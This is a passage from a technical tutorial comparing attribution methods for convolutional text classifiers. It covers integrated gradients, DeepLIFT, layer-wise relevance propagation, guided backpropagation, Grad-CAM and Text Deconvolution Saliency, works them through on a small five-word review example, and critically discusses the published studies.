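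The same argument works for any network with $S(\alpha x) = \alpha S(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $\nabla S(\alpha x) = \nabla S(x)$, so the gradient is constant along the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks without biases, including those with max pooling. In three image networks they tested with biases, gradient × input differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average. When they trained the same designs without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, which they put down to the approximation of the integral. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Someone who wants complete attributions from a single backward pass could therefore consider training a text CNN without biases, though Hesse and colleagues advise checking the effect on accuracy first.

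Averaging does help if the output is a probability. At a score of 6, the probability is so close to 1 that its gradient is small, and gradient × input sums to only 0.015. Integrated gradients sum to 0.498, which is how far the probability rises from the 0.5 that the network gives an empty text. Both methods rank the words the same way, because in this network each method multiplies every word's share of the class score by a single factor.

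### A filter with a threshold

Now give filter A a bias of −0.5. Its response to "great cast" falls from 2.5 to 2.0, and the class score falls from 1.3 to 0.8. Along the path, the response is $2.5\alpha - 0.5$, which is below zero until $\alpha$ reaches 0.2. The ReLU therefore keeps the filter off for the first fifth of the path, and the average gradients of "great" and "cast" are 0.8 times what they were. Integrated gradients give

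$$\text{great } 1.6,\qquad \text{cast } 0.4,\qquad \text{slow } {-1.2}$$

which add up to 0.8, the new score. Gradient × input still gives 2, 0.5 and −1.2, and still adds up to 1.3. The missing −0.5 belongs to the bias.

The accuracy of the estimate here depends on the number of points. With four, at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, filter A is on at every point, so the estimate equals gradient × input and the sum is wrong by 0.5. With twenty points, the sum is exact. With a single point, which is the review itself, integrated gradients from a zero baseline are the same as gradient × input.

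A stronger bias can change the ranking of the words as well as their attribution values. With a bias of −1.5, filter A's pooled response is 1.0 and the class score is −0.2, so the network now classifies the review as negative. Integrated gradients give "great" 0.8, "cast" 0.2 and "slow" −1.2, which makes "slow" the most important word by absolute value. Gradient × input still ranks "great" first, and its attributions still sum to 1.3, which would indicate a clearly positive review.

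Integrated gradients do not fix the problem with pooling, however. If the baseline has the same vector at every position, all of a filter's responses start out equal and each changes linearly to its final value, so the response that ends up largest is the largest throughout. In a one-layer network, each filter therefore pools the same window along the whole path, and only whether the filter is on or off can change, so "superb" still gets zero.

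### Choosing the baseline

Completeness holds for any baseline, so it is no help in choosing one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and uses all-zero embeddings for text. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. This is less convincing for a classifier with fixed pretrained embeddings, because training on the task cannot shrink them. A zero baseline also assigns little attribution to words whose embeddings are close to zero, which Hesse and colleagues warn can be misleading.

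If padding is embedded as all zeros, the network has processed runs of zeros at the ends of short texts, but probably never a text of only zeros. If the padding symbol has a non-zero embedding, the all-zero baseline differs from the padding baseline, which uses an embedding the network has processed.

With an average embedding as the baseline, the attributions explain why the score differs from that of a text made of average words, rather than from that of an empty text. The average of the five embeddings in the review is (0.46, 0.3). In the network without biases, a text with this vector at every position scores 0.61. Integrated gradients from this baseline give "great" 1.54, "cast" 0.35 and "slow" −1.2, which add up to 0.69, the difference between 1.3 and 0.61. The attribution for "great" now reflects only how much more positive it is than an average word. Another practical advantage is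 that the attributions stay the same if we add a constant to every embedding and adjust the biases to match, because the average shifts too, unlike those from gradient × input.

Other baselines in use include samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They recommend that researchers always report which baseline they chose. In the example, a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell what an attribution of 1.54 means.

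Two variants of integrated gradients address the problem that most points on the path do not correspond to real texts. For example, the point halfway between the zero vector and "great" is (1, 0), which is not the embedding of any word in the review. Discretised integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its embedding and leaves the rest of the text in place, so every gradient comes from a mostly intact text.

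Ancona and colleagues point out that the effect of replacing one input with zero can be written as an integral of the gradient, with only that input moving. Adding up a word's attributions from the sequential variant over the numbers in its embedding, before any rescaling, therefore gives exactly the change in score from replacing the word with the baseline. In the network without biases, these changes are the removal effects from the first section, 0.45 for both "great" and "cast" and −1.2 for "slow", which add up to −0.3 and not to the score of 1.3. If only one number per word is needed, a single forward pass per word gives the same answer as the integral.

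### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) also explains the difference between the score and a baseline score, but without a path. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the input and once on the baseline, which they call the reference. They then pass multipliers backwards in place of derivatives. In a linear or convolutional layer, the multiplier is the ordinary weight. At a ReLU, the "Rescale" rule uses the change in output divided by the change in input:

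$$m = \frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}} = \frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$$

Here $z$ is the filter's response to the actual text, $\bar z$ is its response to the baseline, and $f$ is the ReLU. Each route from a word to the score contributes the word's difference from the baseline times the multipliers along that route. The word's attribution is the sum of these contributions.

For filter A with the bias of −0.5, the response rises from −0.5 on all-zero embeddings to 2.0 on the review, a change of 2.5. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2.0. The multiplier is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, so "great" gets 1.6 and "cast" gets 0.4. Integrated gradients gives the same values because the response in a one-layer network changes linearly along the path, so the ReLU's average slope equals the change in its output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT gets this result from two forward passes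 and one backward pass, without approximating an integral.

Max pooling needs its own rule. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT in which the winning position receives everything passed back through the pooling layer, multiplied by the change in the pooled response divided by the change at that position. This ratio is 1 if the baseline has the same vector at every position.

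Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje illustrate a flaw in gradient × input using a ReLU with a single input and a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, gradient × input assigns it zero. When the input is just above 10, the method assigns it slightly more than 10 and assigns the bias −10, although the output has barely changed. DeepLIFT's attribution rises smoothly from zero. A text CNN with negative biases can produce the same jumps in gradient × input when a small change of wording moves a filter past its threshold.

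In deeper networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can differ, because multiplying average slopes layer by layer does not generally give the average slope of the whole network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example with two networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

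DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, depending on how the function is written. In one example, both networks output 1 for inputs of 3 and 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one and 2 and −1 for the other. In experiments, Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients in most cases, except in networks that multiply signals together, such as LSTMs. An ordinary text CNN does not multiply signals together.

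### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, in proportion to what each unit supplied in the forward pass. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, set out the rules for a text CNN almost identical to Kim's. In the linear layer, filter $j$ receives the relevance

$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'}}\,S_c, \qquad z_j = v_{cj}\,p_j + \frac{v_{c0} + \epsilon s}{F}$$

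where $F$ is the number of filters, $s$ is 1 or −1 to match the sign of the score, and $\epsilon$ is a small number called the stabiliser, which stops the denominator from getting close to zero. Arras and colleagues set it to 0.01.

In the max-pooling layer, the winning position takes all of the filter's relevance and the others get nothing.

In the convolution layer, number $d$ in the embedding of the $k$-th word of the pooled window receives

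$$R_{j,k,d} = \frac{z_{j,k,d}}{\sum_{k',d'} z_{j,k',d'}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{j,k,d} = x_{m_j+k-1,\,d}\;w_{j,k,d} + \frac{b_j + \epsilon s_j}{hD}$$

where $h$ is the filter's width, $D$ is the length of an embedding and $s_j$ is 1 for a filter that is on. A word's relevance is the sum over its embedding and over all the filters that pooled a window containing it.

None of these rules mentions a derivative, yet on this network they lead almost exactly to gradient × input. To see why, set $\epsilon$ to zero and let each bias keep its own share instead of passing it on to the words. Filter $j$ then receives $v_{cj}\,p_j$. It passes on a fraction $x\,w/p_j$ of this to each number in its window, because its response $p_j$ is the sum of all those products and the bias. The two factors of $p_j$ cancel:

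$$\frac{x\,w}{p_j}\times v_{cj}\,p_j = v_{cj}\,w\,x$$

This is one component of the embedding times its gradient through filter $j$. Summing over filters and embedding components gives $g_i \cdot x_i$. The two methods also agree at max pooling, where both pass values back only to the winning position, and at ReLU, where neither passes anything back through a filter that is off.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved layer by layer in 2016 that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues showed more generally that LRP is gradient × input with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1. For a tanh they differ, and for a sigmoid the ratio can become very large when the input is close to zero, because the output there is about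 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP stopped giving meaningful attributions on sigmoid networks.

A small stabiliser makes little difference. Poerner and colleagues add $\epsilon$ to the denominator but do not share it among the inputs, so a filter with response $a$ passes on $a/(a+\epsilon)$ of what it would pass on without the stabiliser. For filter A, with a response of 2.5, a stabiliser of 0.01 leaves 99.6%. A stabiliser of 1 leaves 71% for filter A but 60% for filter B, so a large value favours filters with strong responses. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as softening the on/off step of the ReLU and treats it as an advantage in deep image networks, where gradient × input is noisy. A one-layer text CNN has much less of this noise.

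### Where the bias goes

Sources disagree about when LRP equals gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases, while Ancona and colleagues prove it for ReLU networks in general. Each claim holds for some version of LRP, because the equivalence depends on how LRP treats biases.

In Poerner and colleagues' version of LRP, the bias keeps its own share of the relevance. LRP then matches gradient × input with or without biases, but the bias's share is not assigned to any word. Arras and colleagues instead divide each bias equally among the inputs in the window, so the words' relevance always adds up to the class score. If filter A has a bias of −0.5, each of the two words in the window receives −0.25. Ignoring the tiny effect of the stabiliser, the methods now compare as follows.

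| Word | Gradient × input; LRP with the bias kept separate | Integrated gradients; DeepLIFT | LRP with the bias divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| cast | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns have the same total but divide it differently among the words. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scale down both words' contributions to filter A by the same factor, so "great" still has four times as much as "cast". Dividing the bias equally gives "great" seven times as much. Equal division can also reverse a sign. With a bias of −1.5, "cast" would get −0.25, although it raises filter A's response. It can also give relevance to a word that has no effect on a filter. If filter B had a bias of −0.5, "but" would get 0.2, although its weights in that filter are zero.

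Dividing the bias equally among the words seems to have little justification beyond making the total correct. A bias of −0.5 cancels some of what "great" and "cast" contributed, so it seems more natural to divide the bias in proportion to their contributions. But when a filter's bias is small compared with its response, all three columns are nearly the same, and the choice hardly matters.

### What comparisons of LRP with saliency measure

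This near-equivalence changes how to interpret much of the literature on text CNNs. Arras and colleagues report that LRP identifies relevant words better than sensitivity analysis, which scores each word by the squared length of its gradient. Since LRP on their network is close to gradient × input, the experiment mostly compares gradient × input with the gradient alone. LRP probably did better because it in effect multiplies the gradient by the embedding and keeps the sign. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether propagating relevance is better than propagating derivatives.

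Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that LRP and gradient × input for the class score are equivalent for their own CNNs, though not for the other networks they tested. The two therefore count as one method in their CNN results, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation. It would also be a mistake to choose LRP over "saliency" for a text CNN and write special code for it, since multiplying the ordinary gradient by the embedding gives almost the same map.

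The equivalence holds only for the $\epsilon$ rule described here. LRP also has rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. These are common for deep image networks, and results for them do not apply to gradient × input.

### Guided backpropagation and the weight-randomisation test

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient in another way, by passing it back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on and the gradient is positive. For the class score of the five-word review, the gradient arriving at filter A is 1 and the one arriving at filter B is −0.8, so only filter A's gradient passes. "Great" and "cast" keep their gradients, but "slow" gets zero. On a one-layer text classifier, guided backpropagation is therefore the ordinary gradient with every filter that counts against the class left out.

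On images, guided backpropagation produces unusually clean maps, and researchers have debated whether these reflect the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes when the network loses what it learned cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

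In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. Rank correlations between absolute values stayed high, but correlations between signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which leaves the outline of the image in the map whatever the gradient is.

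An earlier exchange had also concerned the sign of attributions. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients do differ between the two when signed attributions are compared.

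Later replies questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that pure noise does very well on the test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. When they blurred parts of an image and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than plain gradients. Their explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure.

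In the five-word review, replacing the final layer's weights, 1 and −0.8, with −0.3 and 0.6 changes gradient × input to −0.6 for "great", −0.15 for "cast" and 0.9 for "slow", so every non-zero contribution has the opposite sign. "Superb" and "but" still get zero, and "great" still gets four times as much as "cast". These similarities are correct, because the filters pool the same windows as before. With guided backpropagation, "great" and "cast" now get zero and "slow" does not. The method's failure on deep image networks therefore does not necessarily apply to a shallow text classifier. A better reason to avoid it there is that it gives zero to words with negative contributions, such as "slow" under the original weights.

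Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) provide some direct evidence on text, though from a different kind of network. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, they randomised a BERT sentiment classifier and found that integrated gradients changed straight away, with a typical similarity to the original close to zero. They attribute this to summing scores over each word's embedding, where positive and negative values cancel and no outline of the input survives. But part of the contrast with images may come from the measure, because they used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they used rank correlation on the image maps, those also lost their similarity as soon as the last layer was random.

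## Finding high-contribution positions in the feature maps

A filter responds to a window of several words, and max pooling keeps or discards the whole window, so it makes sense to divide the class score among positions in the feature map before dividing it among words. In a network with several convolutional layers, position scores also show which parts of a hidden layer the classifier used.

### Gradient × activation

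The responses of all the filters at position $i$ of a feature map form a list of numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{a}_i$. The score of the position is the dot product of this vector and the gradient of the class score there:

$$r_i = \mathbf{a}_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{a}_i}$$

This is gradient × input with a hidden layer in place of the embeddings, and it has the same justification. It estimates how far the class score would drop if the activations at that position were zero. In "great cast superb but slow", it gives:

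| Position in the feature map | Window | Activation (filter A, filter B) | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great cast | (2.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 2 | cast superb | (0, −1.8) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | superb but | (2.05, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | but slow | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.8) | −1.2 |

Position 3 scores zero despite an activation of 2.05, because filter A's pooled value came from position 1. The four scores add up to the class score of 1.3. In any one-layer network, the position scores add up to the class score minus the final layer's bias, $S_c - v_{c0}$. The filters' biases cause no shortfall, because each activation already includes its filter's bias. If filter A has a bias of −0.5, position 1 scores 2.0 and the four scores add up to the new class score of 0.8, whereas gradient × input at the words still adds up to 1.3. In deeper networks, the biases of any layers above the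 chosen one still account for part of the class score.

Kim's network has filters of widths 3, 4 and 5, so the tenth position covers three words in one set of feature maps, four in another and five in the third. A program should therefore match up the windows before adding scores across widths.

### Filters and positions

Some researchers use the activation alone to measure importance. Koupaee and Wang (2018) did this in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, with a network whose filters cover one word each. They averaged the convolution values for each part of speech and compared the resulting ranking with the one from gradients. The two were nearly identical, with adjectives and adverbs first for sentiment. But averages over a whole test set can agree even if the two methods disagree about most individual sentences.

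Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) made a more direct comparison in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, using a sentiment classifier of Kim's design with 256 filters and an extra layer of ten units after pooling. For each of 100 sentences, they switched off one filter at a time and recorded the change in the output. The average correlation with this change was 0.99 for gradient × activation and 0.19 for activation alone. A filter with a large activation can still lower the class score, or have little effect on it because the later layers give the filter little or no weight.

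Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that the 0.99 is partly an artefact, since switching off single filters is much like measuring a gradient in large steps. The experiment also tested whole filters rather than single positions. In the example, switching off filter A lowers the score by 2.5, exactly as gradient × activation predicts, because the filter loses all its windows at once. Setting only position 1 to zero lowers the score by 0.45, because the filter then pools "superb but". The experiment is therefore good evidence for ranking filters by gradient × activation, but it does not show how well the method ranks positions.

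They prefer a measure of their own, conductance, which carries integrated gradients through a hidden unit. For a unit with activation $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i-\bar x_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with the derivatives taken along the path from the baseline to the text. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. Conductance correlated less well with the filter test, at 0.88, but it avoids two faults that gradient × activation shares with gradient × input: scores of zero where the layers above have levelled off, and sudden jumps near a threshold. In a one-layer network without biases, the two measures agree, just as integrated gradients and gradient × input do.

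### Mapping a position back to words

A high-scoring position is useful to a reader only once it has been traced back to the words that can affect it, its receptive field. In the first layer, this is the filter's window. Each further layer reads several neighbouring positions of the layer below, so the field widens. If the filters move one position at a time and layer $l$ has filters of width $h_l$, a position in layer $L$ covers

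$$1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(h_l - 1)$$

words. With filters of width 5, that is 5 words in the first layer, then 9, 13 and 17. If a network also pools between layers, the field widens faster. After a pooling layer that halves the length of the feature map, for instance, each step to the next position moves two words along the text.

Padding affects which words a position covers. Without padding, position 10 in the first layer covers words 10 to 14. Many programs add zeros at both ends so that the feature map stays as long as the text, and position 10 then covers words 8 to 12. Confusing the two cases shifts the highlighted words by two places per layer.

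A position's receptive field contains every word that could have affected it, but not all of them did, and some have more routes to it than others. When both layers have filters of width 5, a second-layer position covers nine words. The middle word reaches it through five first-layer positions, and the first and last words through one each. If we add a second layer of width 2 to the example, its first position covers "great cast superb". Shading all three words would give "superb" credit even if the position depended only on "great cast".

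A second backward pass can divide a position's score among the words. We hold the gradient at the chosen position fixed, treat its dot product with the activation vector as the output, and compute gradient × input for the words. In the one-layer example, this divides position 1's score of 2.5 into 2 for "great" and 0.5 for "cast". Any biases below the chosen layer account for part of the score, as they usually do with gradient × input.

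### What the top positions detect

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, used gradient × activation to choose positions, then tried to describe in words what each position had detected. They trained two networks, both with pretrained 300-dimensional embeddings, filters of width 5, and a single max-pooling layer and a fully connected layer at the end.

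| | Film reviews (MR) | News (AG's News) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 4 |
| Training texts | 9,596 | 120,000 |
| Length after padding | 56 | 195 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 4 |
| Filters per layer | 128, 64, 32 | 512, 256, 128, 64 |
| Accuracy | 79.96% | 92.05% |
| Accuracy of an earlier CNN | 81.50% | 91.45% |
| Matching rate | 0.934 | 0.843 |

For each test text, they took the three highest-scoring positions in the first convolutional layer, each of which covers five words. They then generated an artificial input for each position. Starting from random embeddings, they adjusted the input step by step until it produced activations like those of the real text. With $\mathbf{a}$ for the real activation vector, $\mathbf{a}'$ for the artificial one and $\hat X$ for the embeddings in the receptive field, they maximised

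$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}' - \lambda_1\lVert\hat X\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sim}(\hat X)$$

The first penalty keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. The $\mathrm{Sim}$ term rewards embeddings that point in similar directions, so that their average is meaningful. The last step averages the five embeddings and lists the vocabulary words closest to the result.

For a positive review of a children's adventure film, the chosen windows included "good", "adventure" and "spirit", and the nearest words included "smartly", "gritty" and "unflinching". For a negative review, they included "terribly", "unwatchable" and "brainless", but also "jonah", "ship" and "painted". The lists for a sports story included names of players and teams, such as "Elarton" and "Newcastle", along with "hushed" and "Sobering". The lists usually suggest the right topic or sentiment, but they also contain quite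 a few unrelated words.

The matching rate in the table is Yuan and colleagues' numerical test. For each text, they combined the five nearest words for each of the three positions into an artificial 15-word text and ran the same network on it. The network gave the artificial text the same class as the original for 93.4% of film reviews and 84.3% of news stories. They think the news rate is lower because the stories are longer. The number of classes probably matters too, since random guessing would match half the time with two balanced classes but only a quarter of the time with four. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the rates are 87% and 79%, which is a slightly smaller gap.

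These rates are well above chance, but they do not show that gradient × activation chose the right positions. Yuan and colleagues report no control with random or lowest-scoring positions. Such a control is particularly important here because the gradient only helps to select a position, and the optimisation that then describes it uses only the activation vector.

A position that contributed nothing to the score can still count as a match, as position 3 does in the five-word review. Its activation vector, (2.05, 0), points the same way as position 1's, (2.5, 0). Leaving the similarity term aside, the optimised input for each is praise followed by a neutral word. The average of that input lies in the direction (2, 1), and the nearest words are "great" and "superb" in both cases. The network classifies "great superb" as positive, so both positions count as matches. In a real review, random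 positions might do much worse than the top three, but only an experiment could show by how much.

A simpler comparison, running the network on only the original words in the chosen windows, is also missing. Three windows of five words contain up to 15 words, as many as the artificial text. This comparison would have shown how much of the evidence was in those windows, without any optimisation.

Yuan and colleagues also make a mistake in explaining why they multiply by the activation. They write that because the trained weights are fixed, the gradient at a position does not depend on the input. This would be true if every layer above the position were linear, but their networks contain ReLU and max pooling, so the gradient depends on which ReLUs are active and which positions the pooling selects. For instance, removing the first two words of the review raised the gradient of "superb" from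 zero to (1, 0) without changing any weight. The mistake does not affect their formula, but anyone who reused one text's gradients for another because of it would get wrong scores. They also give a better reason for multiplying, which is that a gradient alone measures sensitivity and not contribution.

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) later applied the same formula to a transformer, BERT, in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*. They averaged BERT's hidden vectors over a sentence, trained a small classifier on the average, and scored each position by the dot product of its vector and the gradient at the average. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the swapped words scored much higher than they had before the swap. Averaging gives every position the same gradient, so no position loses its score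 because another was slightly stronger. But each position in BERT can draw on the whole sentence, so a high score at a word's position does not necessarily mean that the word itself supplied the information.

To find neurons related to a concept in large language models, *NEAT* (2025) switches neurons off one at a time and measures how the probabilities of a list of related words change. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used attribution methods to score features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from GPT-2 Small's activations. The methods agreed with one another far better than with the measured effects of changing those features.

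### Grad-CAM and its version for text

*Grad-CAM* (2016), a well-known method in image research, scores positions in a hidden layer. It works like gradient × activation, except that it averages each filter's gradient over all positions of the feature map before multiplying, so every position in the map gets the same weight.

Grad-CAM's gradient averaging comes from an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), for networks that average each feature map before the final layer. In those networks, a feature map's gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. With max pooling, the gradient is concentrated at one position, and averaging spreads it over positions that max pooling discarded. In the example, filter A's average gradient is 0.25 and filter B's is −0.2. If we use the activations after ReLU, Grad-CAM gives position 1 a score of 0.63 and position 3 a score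 of 0.51, although position 3 contributed nothing.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) showed that Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients over positions, often highlights larger and smoother regions of photographs than the network used. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging, which makes it the same as gradient × activation. They prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, each position's HiResCAM score is exactly what that position adds to the class score. Anyone applying image software to a text CNN should therefore check whether it averages the gradients.

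Grad-CAM-Text avoids the problem by starting from the pooled responses. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, developed it for a CNN with a hidden layer of 150 units between pooling and output, and tested it on human readers. The effect of filter $j$ on class $c$ is

$$E_{c,j} = \max\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p_j},\,0\right) p_j$$

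The maximum keeps only the filters that count in favour of the class. Each word's score is then the sum of the effects of all the filters whose pooled window contains it. The method selects the non-overlapping pooled windows whose word scores have the highest sum. To find evidence against the class, it uses the negative derivatives instead.

In the example, filter A has an effect of 2.5 and filter B has none, so "great" and "cast" both get 2.5 and the window "great cast" gets 5. The words "but" and "slow" both get 1.2 as evidence against the class. The method does not divide a filter's effect within its window, so "but" counts as much as "slow", even though filter B's output doesn't depend on it. This matters less if people see whole windows, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni intended. The method also favours wide filters. A filter of width 4 adds its effect to four words and one of width 2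 adds it to only two, so if their effects are equal, the wider filter's window gets twice the total.

Because Grad-CAM-Text separates positive and negative derivatives, it can also list the same words as evidence both for and against a class. In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a product review as positive with a probability of only 0.514. The method listed "I wanted : These" as evidence for the positive class and "not what I wanted" as evidence against it, although the two windows overlap in the review. Adding the signed effects would have shown which side was stronger. The top evidence for the positive class was "comfortably in my hand", but the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably". A four-word filter that covers the whole phrase "comfortably in my hand" cannot also cover "didn't", so the explanation may accurately reflect a mistake by the network.

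### Text Deconvolution Saliency

Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS) projects the feature maps back to the words without using gradients. Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018), in *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, adapted it from a technique for visualising image networks. It takes the responses before max pooling, multiplies each by its filter's weights and adds the results at the words that the window covers. The sum of the resulting vector's entries is the word's score. For word $t$, with $a_{ij}$ for the response of filter $j$ at position $i$ after ReLU,

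$$\mathrm{TDS}_t = \sum_d \Bigl(\sum_j\sum_{k=1}^{h} a_{t-k+1,\,j}\,w_{j,k}\Bigr)_d$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vector. In the example, this gives "great" 2.5, "cast" 1.25, "superb" 2.05, "but" about 1.03 and "slow" −1.5. "Superb" comes second, because TDS includes windows that max pooling discards.

The signs of the TDS scores only reflect how the embeddings happen to be arranged, even though they seem to separate praise from criticism here. The plain mean of a gradient has the same weakness. Reversing the sign of the first number in every embedding and filter would give "great" a score of −2.5 and "slow" a score of 1.5. TDS also leaves out the final layers, so it produces only one map per text, whichever class we want to explain.

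Vanni and colleagues mainly wanted to find patterns of interest to linguists, rather than explain individual predictions. They trained networks to recognise the sentiment of English film reviews, who gave French presidential speeches and who wrote Latin texts, with accuracies of 97%, 91% and 93%. A standard statistical method based on word frequencies reached 90%, 89% and 84%. In a speech by Emmanuel Macron, TDS highlighted "transformations profondes" ("profound transformations"). Neither word is especially typical of Macron, but the two often occur near each other in his speeches. Such examples can give linguists ideas to follow up, but they are weak evidence about the method, since the team showed only passages where the frequency method failed and TDS seemed to succeed. The high accuracies measure how well the networks classify texts, and would be the same if the maps were wrong.

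A later paper by some of the same researchers, *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, by Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020), acknowledges that TDS cannot tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their example is "poverty" in Donald Trump's inaugural address. TDS gave it a high score, yet Trump rarely used the word and it was more typical of Lyndon Johnson. Their weighted version, wTDS, requires a different network, in which the projection back to the words is a layer of the classifier itself. It takes one word's projected vector $\hat x_t$ and passes it alone through the last two layers:

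$$\mathrm{wTDS}_t = d + C\,\mathrm{relu}(b + A_t\hat x_t)$$

Here $A_t$ contains the first-layer weights that apply to word $t$, $C$ contains the second-layer weights, and $b$ and $d$ are the biases. The result has one number per class, and "poverty" now gets a small negative score for Trump.

This solves the problem of the class, but the scores do not generally add up to the class score because every word receives the biases in full. Passing words through the ReLU one at a time also misses combinations. Suppose two words each add 1 to a hidden unit with a bias of −1.5. Together they activate it, giving an output of 0.5, but neither does so alone, so wTDS gives neither word credit for it.

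### Deliberate and accidental windows

Tracing each pooled response back to its window gives a complete list of the windows that affected the score, but the list can be misleading because max pooling selects a window for every filter, even if nothing in the text resembles what the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues call a window deliberate if it was selected because the filter responded strongly to it, and accidental if it was selected only because every other window scored even lower. In a short positive product review, one of their filters for negative reviews pooled "looking and offers", a phrase that doesn't express a complaint.

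To separate the two kinds, they give each filter a threshold, in four steps:

1. Assign the filter to the class for which it has the largest weight in the final layer.
2. Run the network on many texts, and record the filter's pooled response and whether the network predicted the filter's class.
3. For a possible threshold, take the texts where the response reaches it and find the proportion in which the network predicted the filter's class. This proportion is the threshold's purity.
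4. Choose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75.

For example, if a positive filter's response reaches 1.2 in eight reviews and the network classifies six of them as positive, the purity at 1.2 is 0.75.

They then replaced ReLU with a function that sets every response below its filter's threshold to zero. On a set of film reviews, this discarded about 44% of the pooled responses, yet accuracy rose slightly. One filter was so uninformative that it lost 99.99% of its responses. Results on reviews of electronic products were similar. The test is useful because it changes the network's computation rather than relying on someone's judgment of whether the remaining windows look sensible.

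Discarded windows may still have contributed to a particular prediction. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, so it can stay the same even when the scores change a great deal. If filter B had a threshold of 1.6 in the five-word review, its response of 1.5 would become zero. The class score would rise from 1.3 to 2.5 and the prediction would still be positive, but the explanation would omit "slow", the only criticism in the review. The threshold also depends on how often the filter agrees with the final prediction. Jacovi and colleagues note that this agreement weakens as a network gets more filters, so 0.75 may not suit a larger network. Thresholds make a list of windows shorter and easier to read, but for a complete account of one prediction it is safer to keep every pooled response and sort by contribution.

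### Slot scores and negative n-grams

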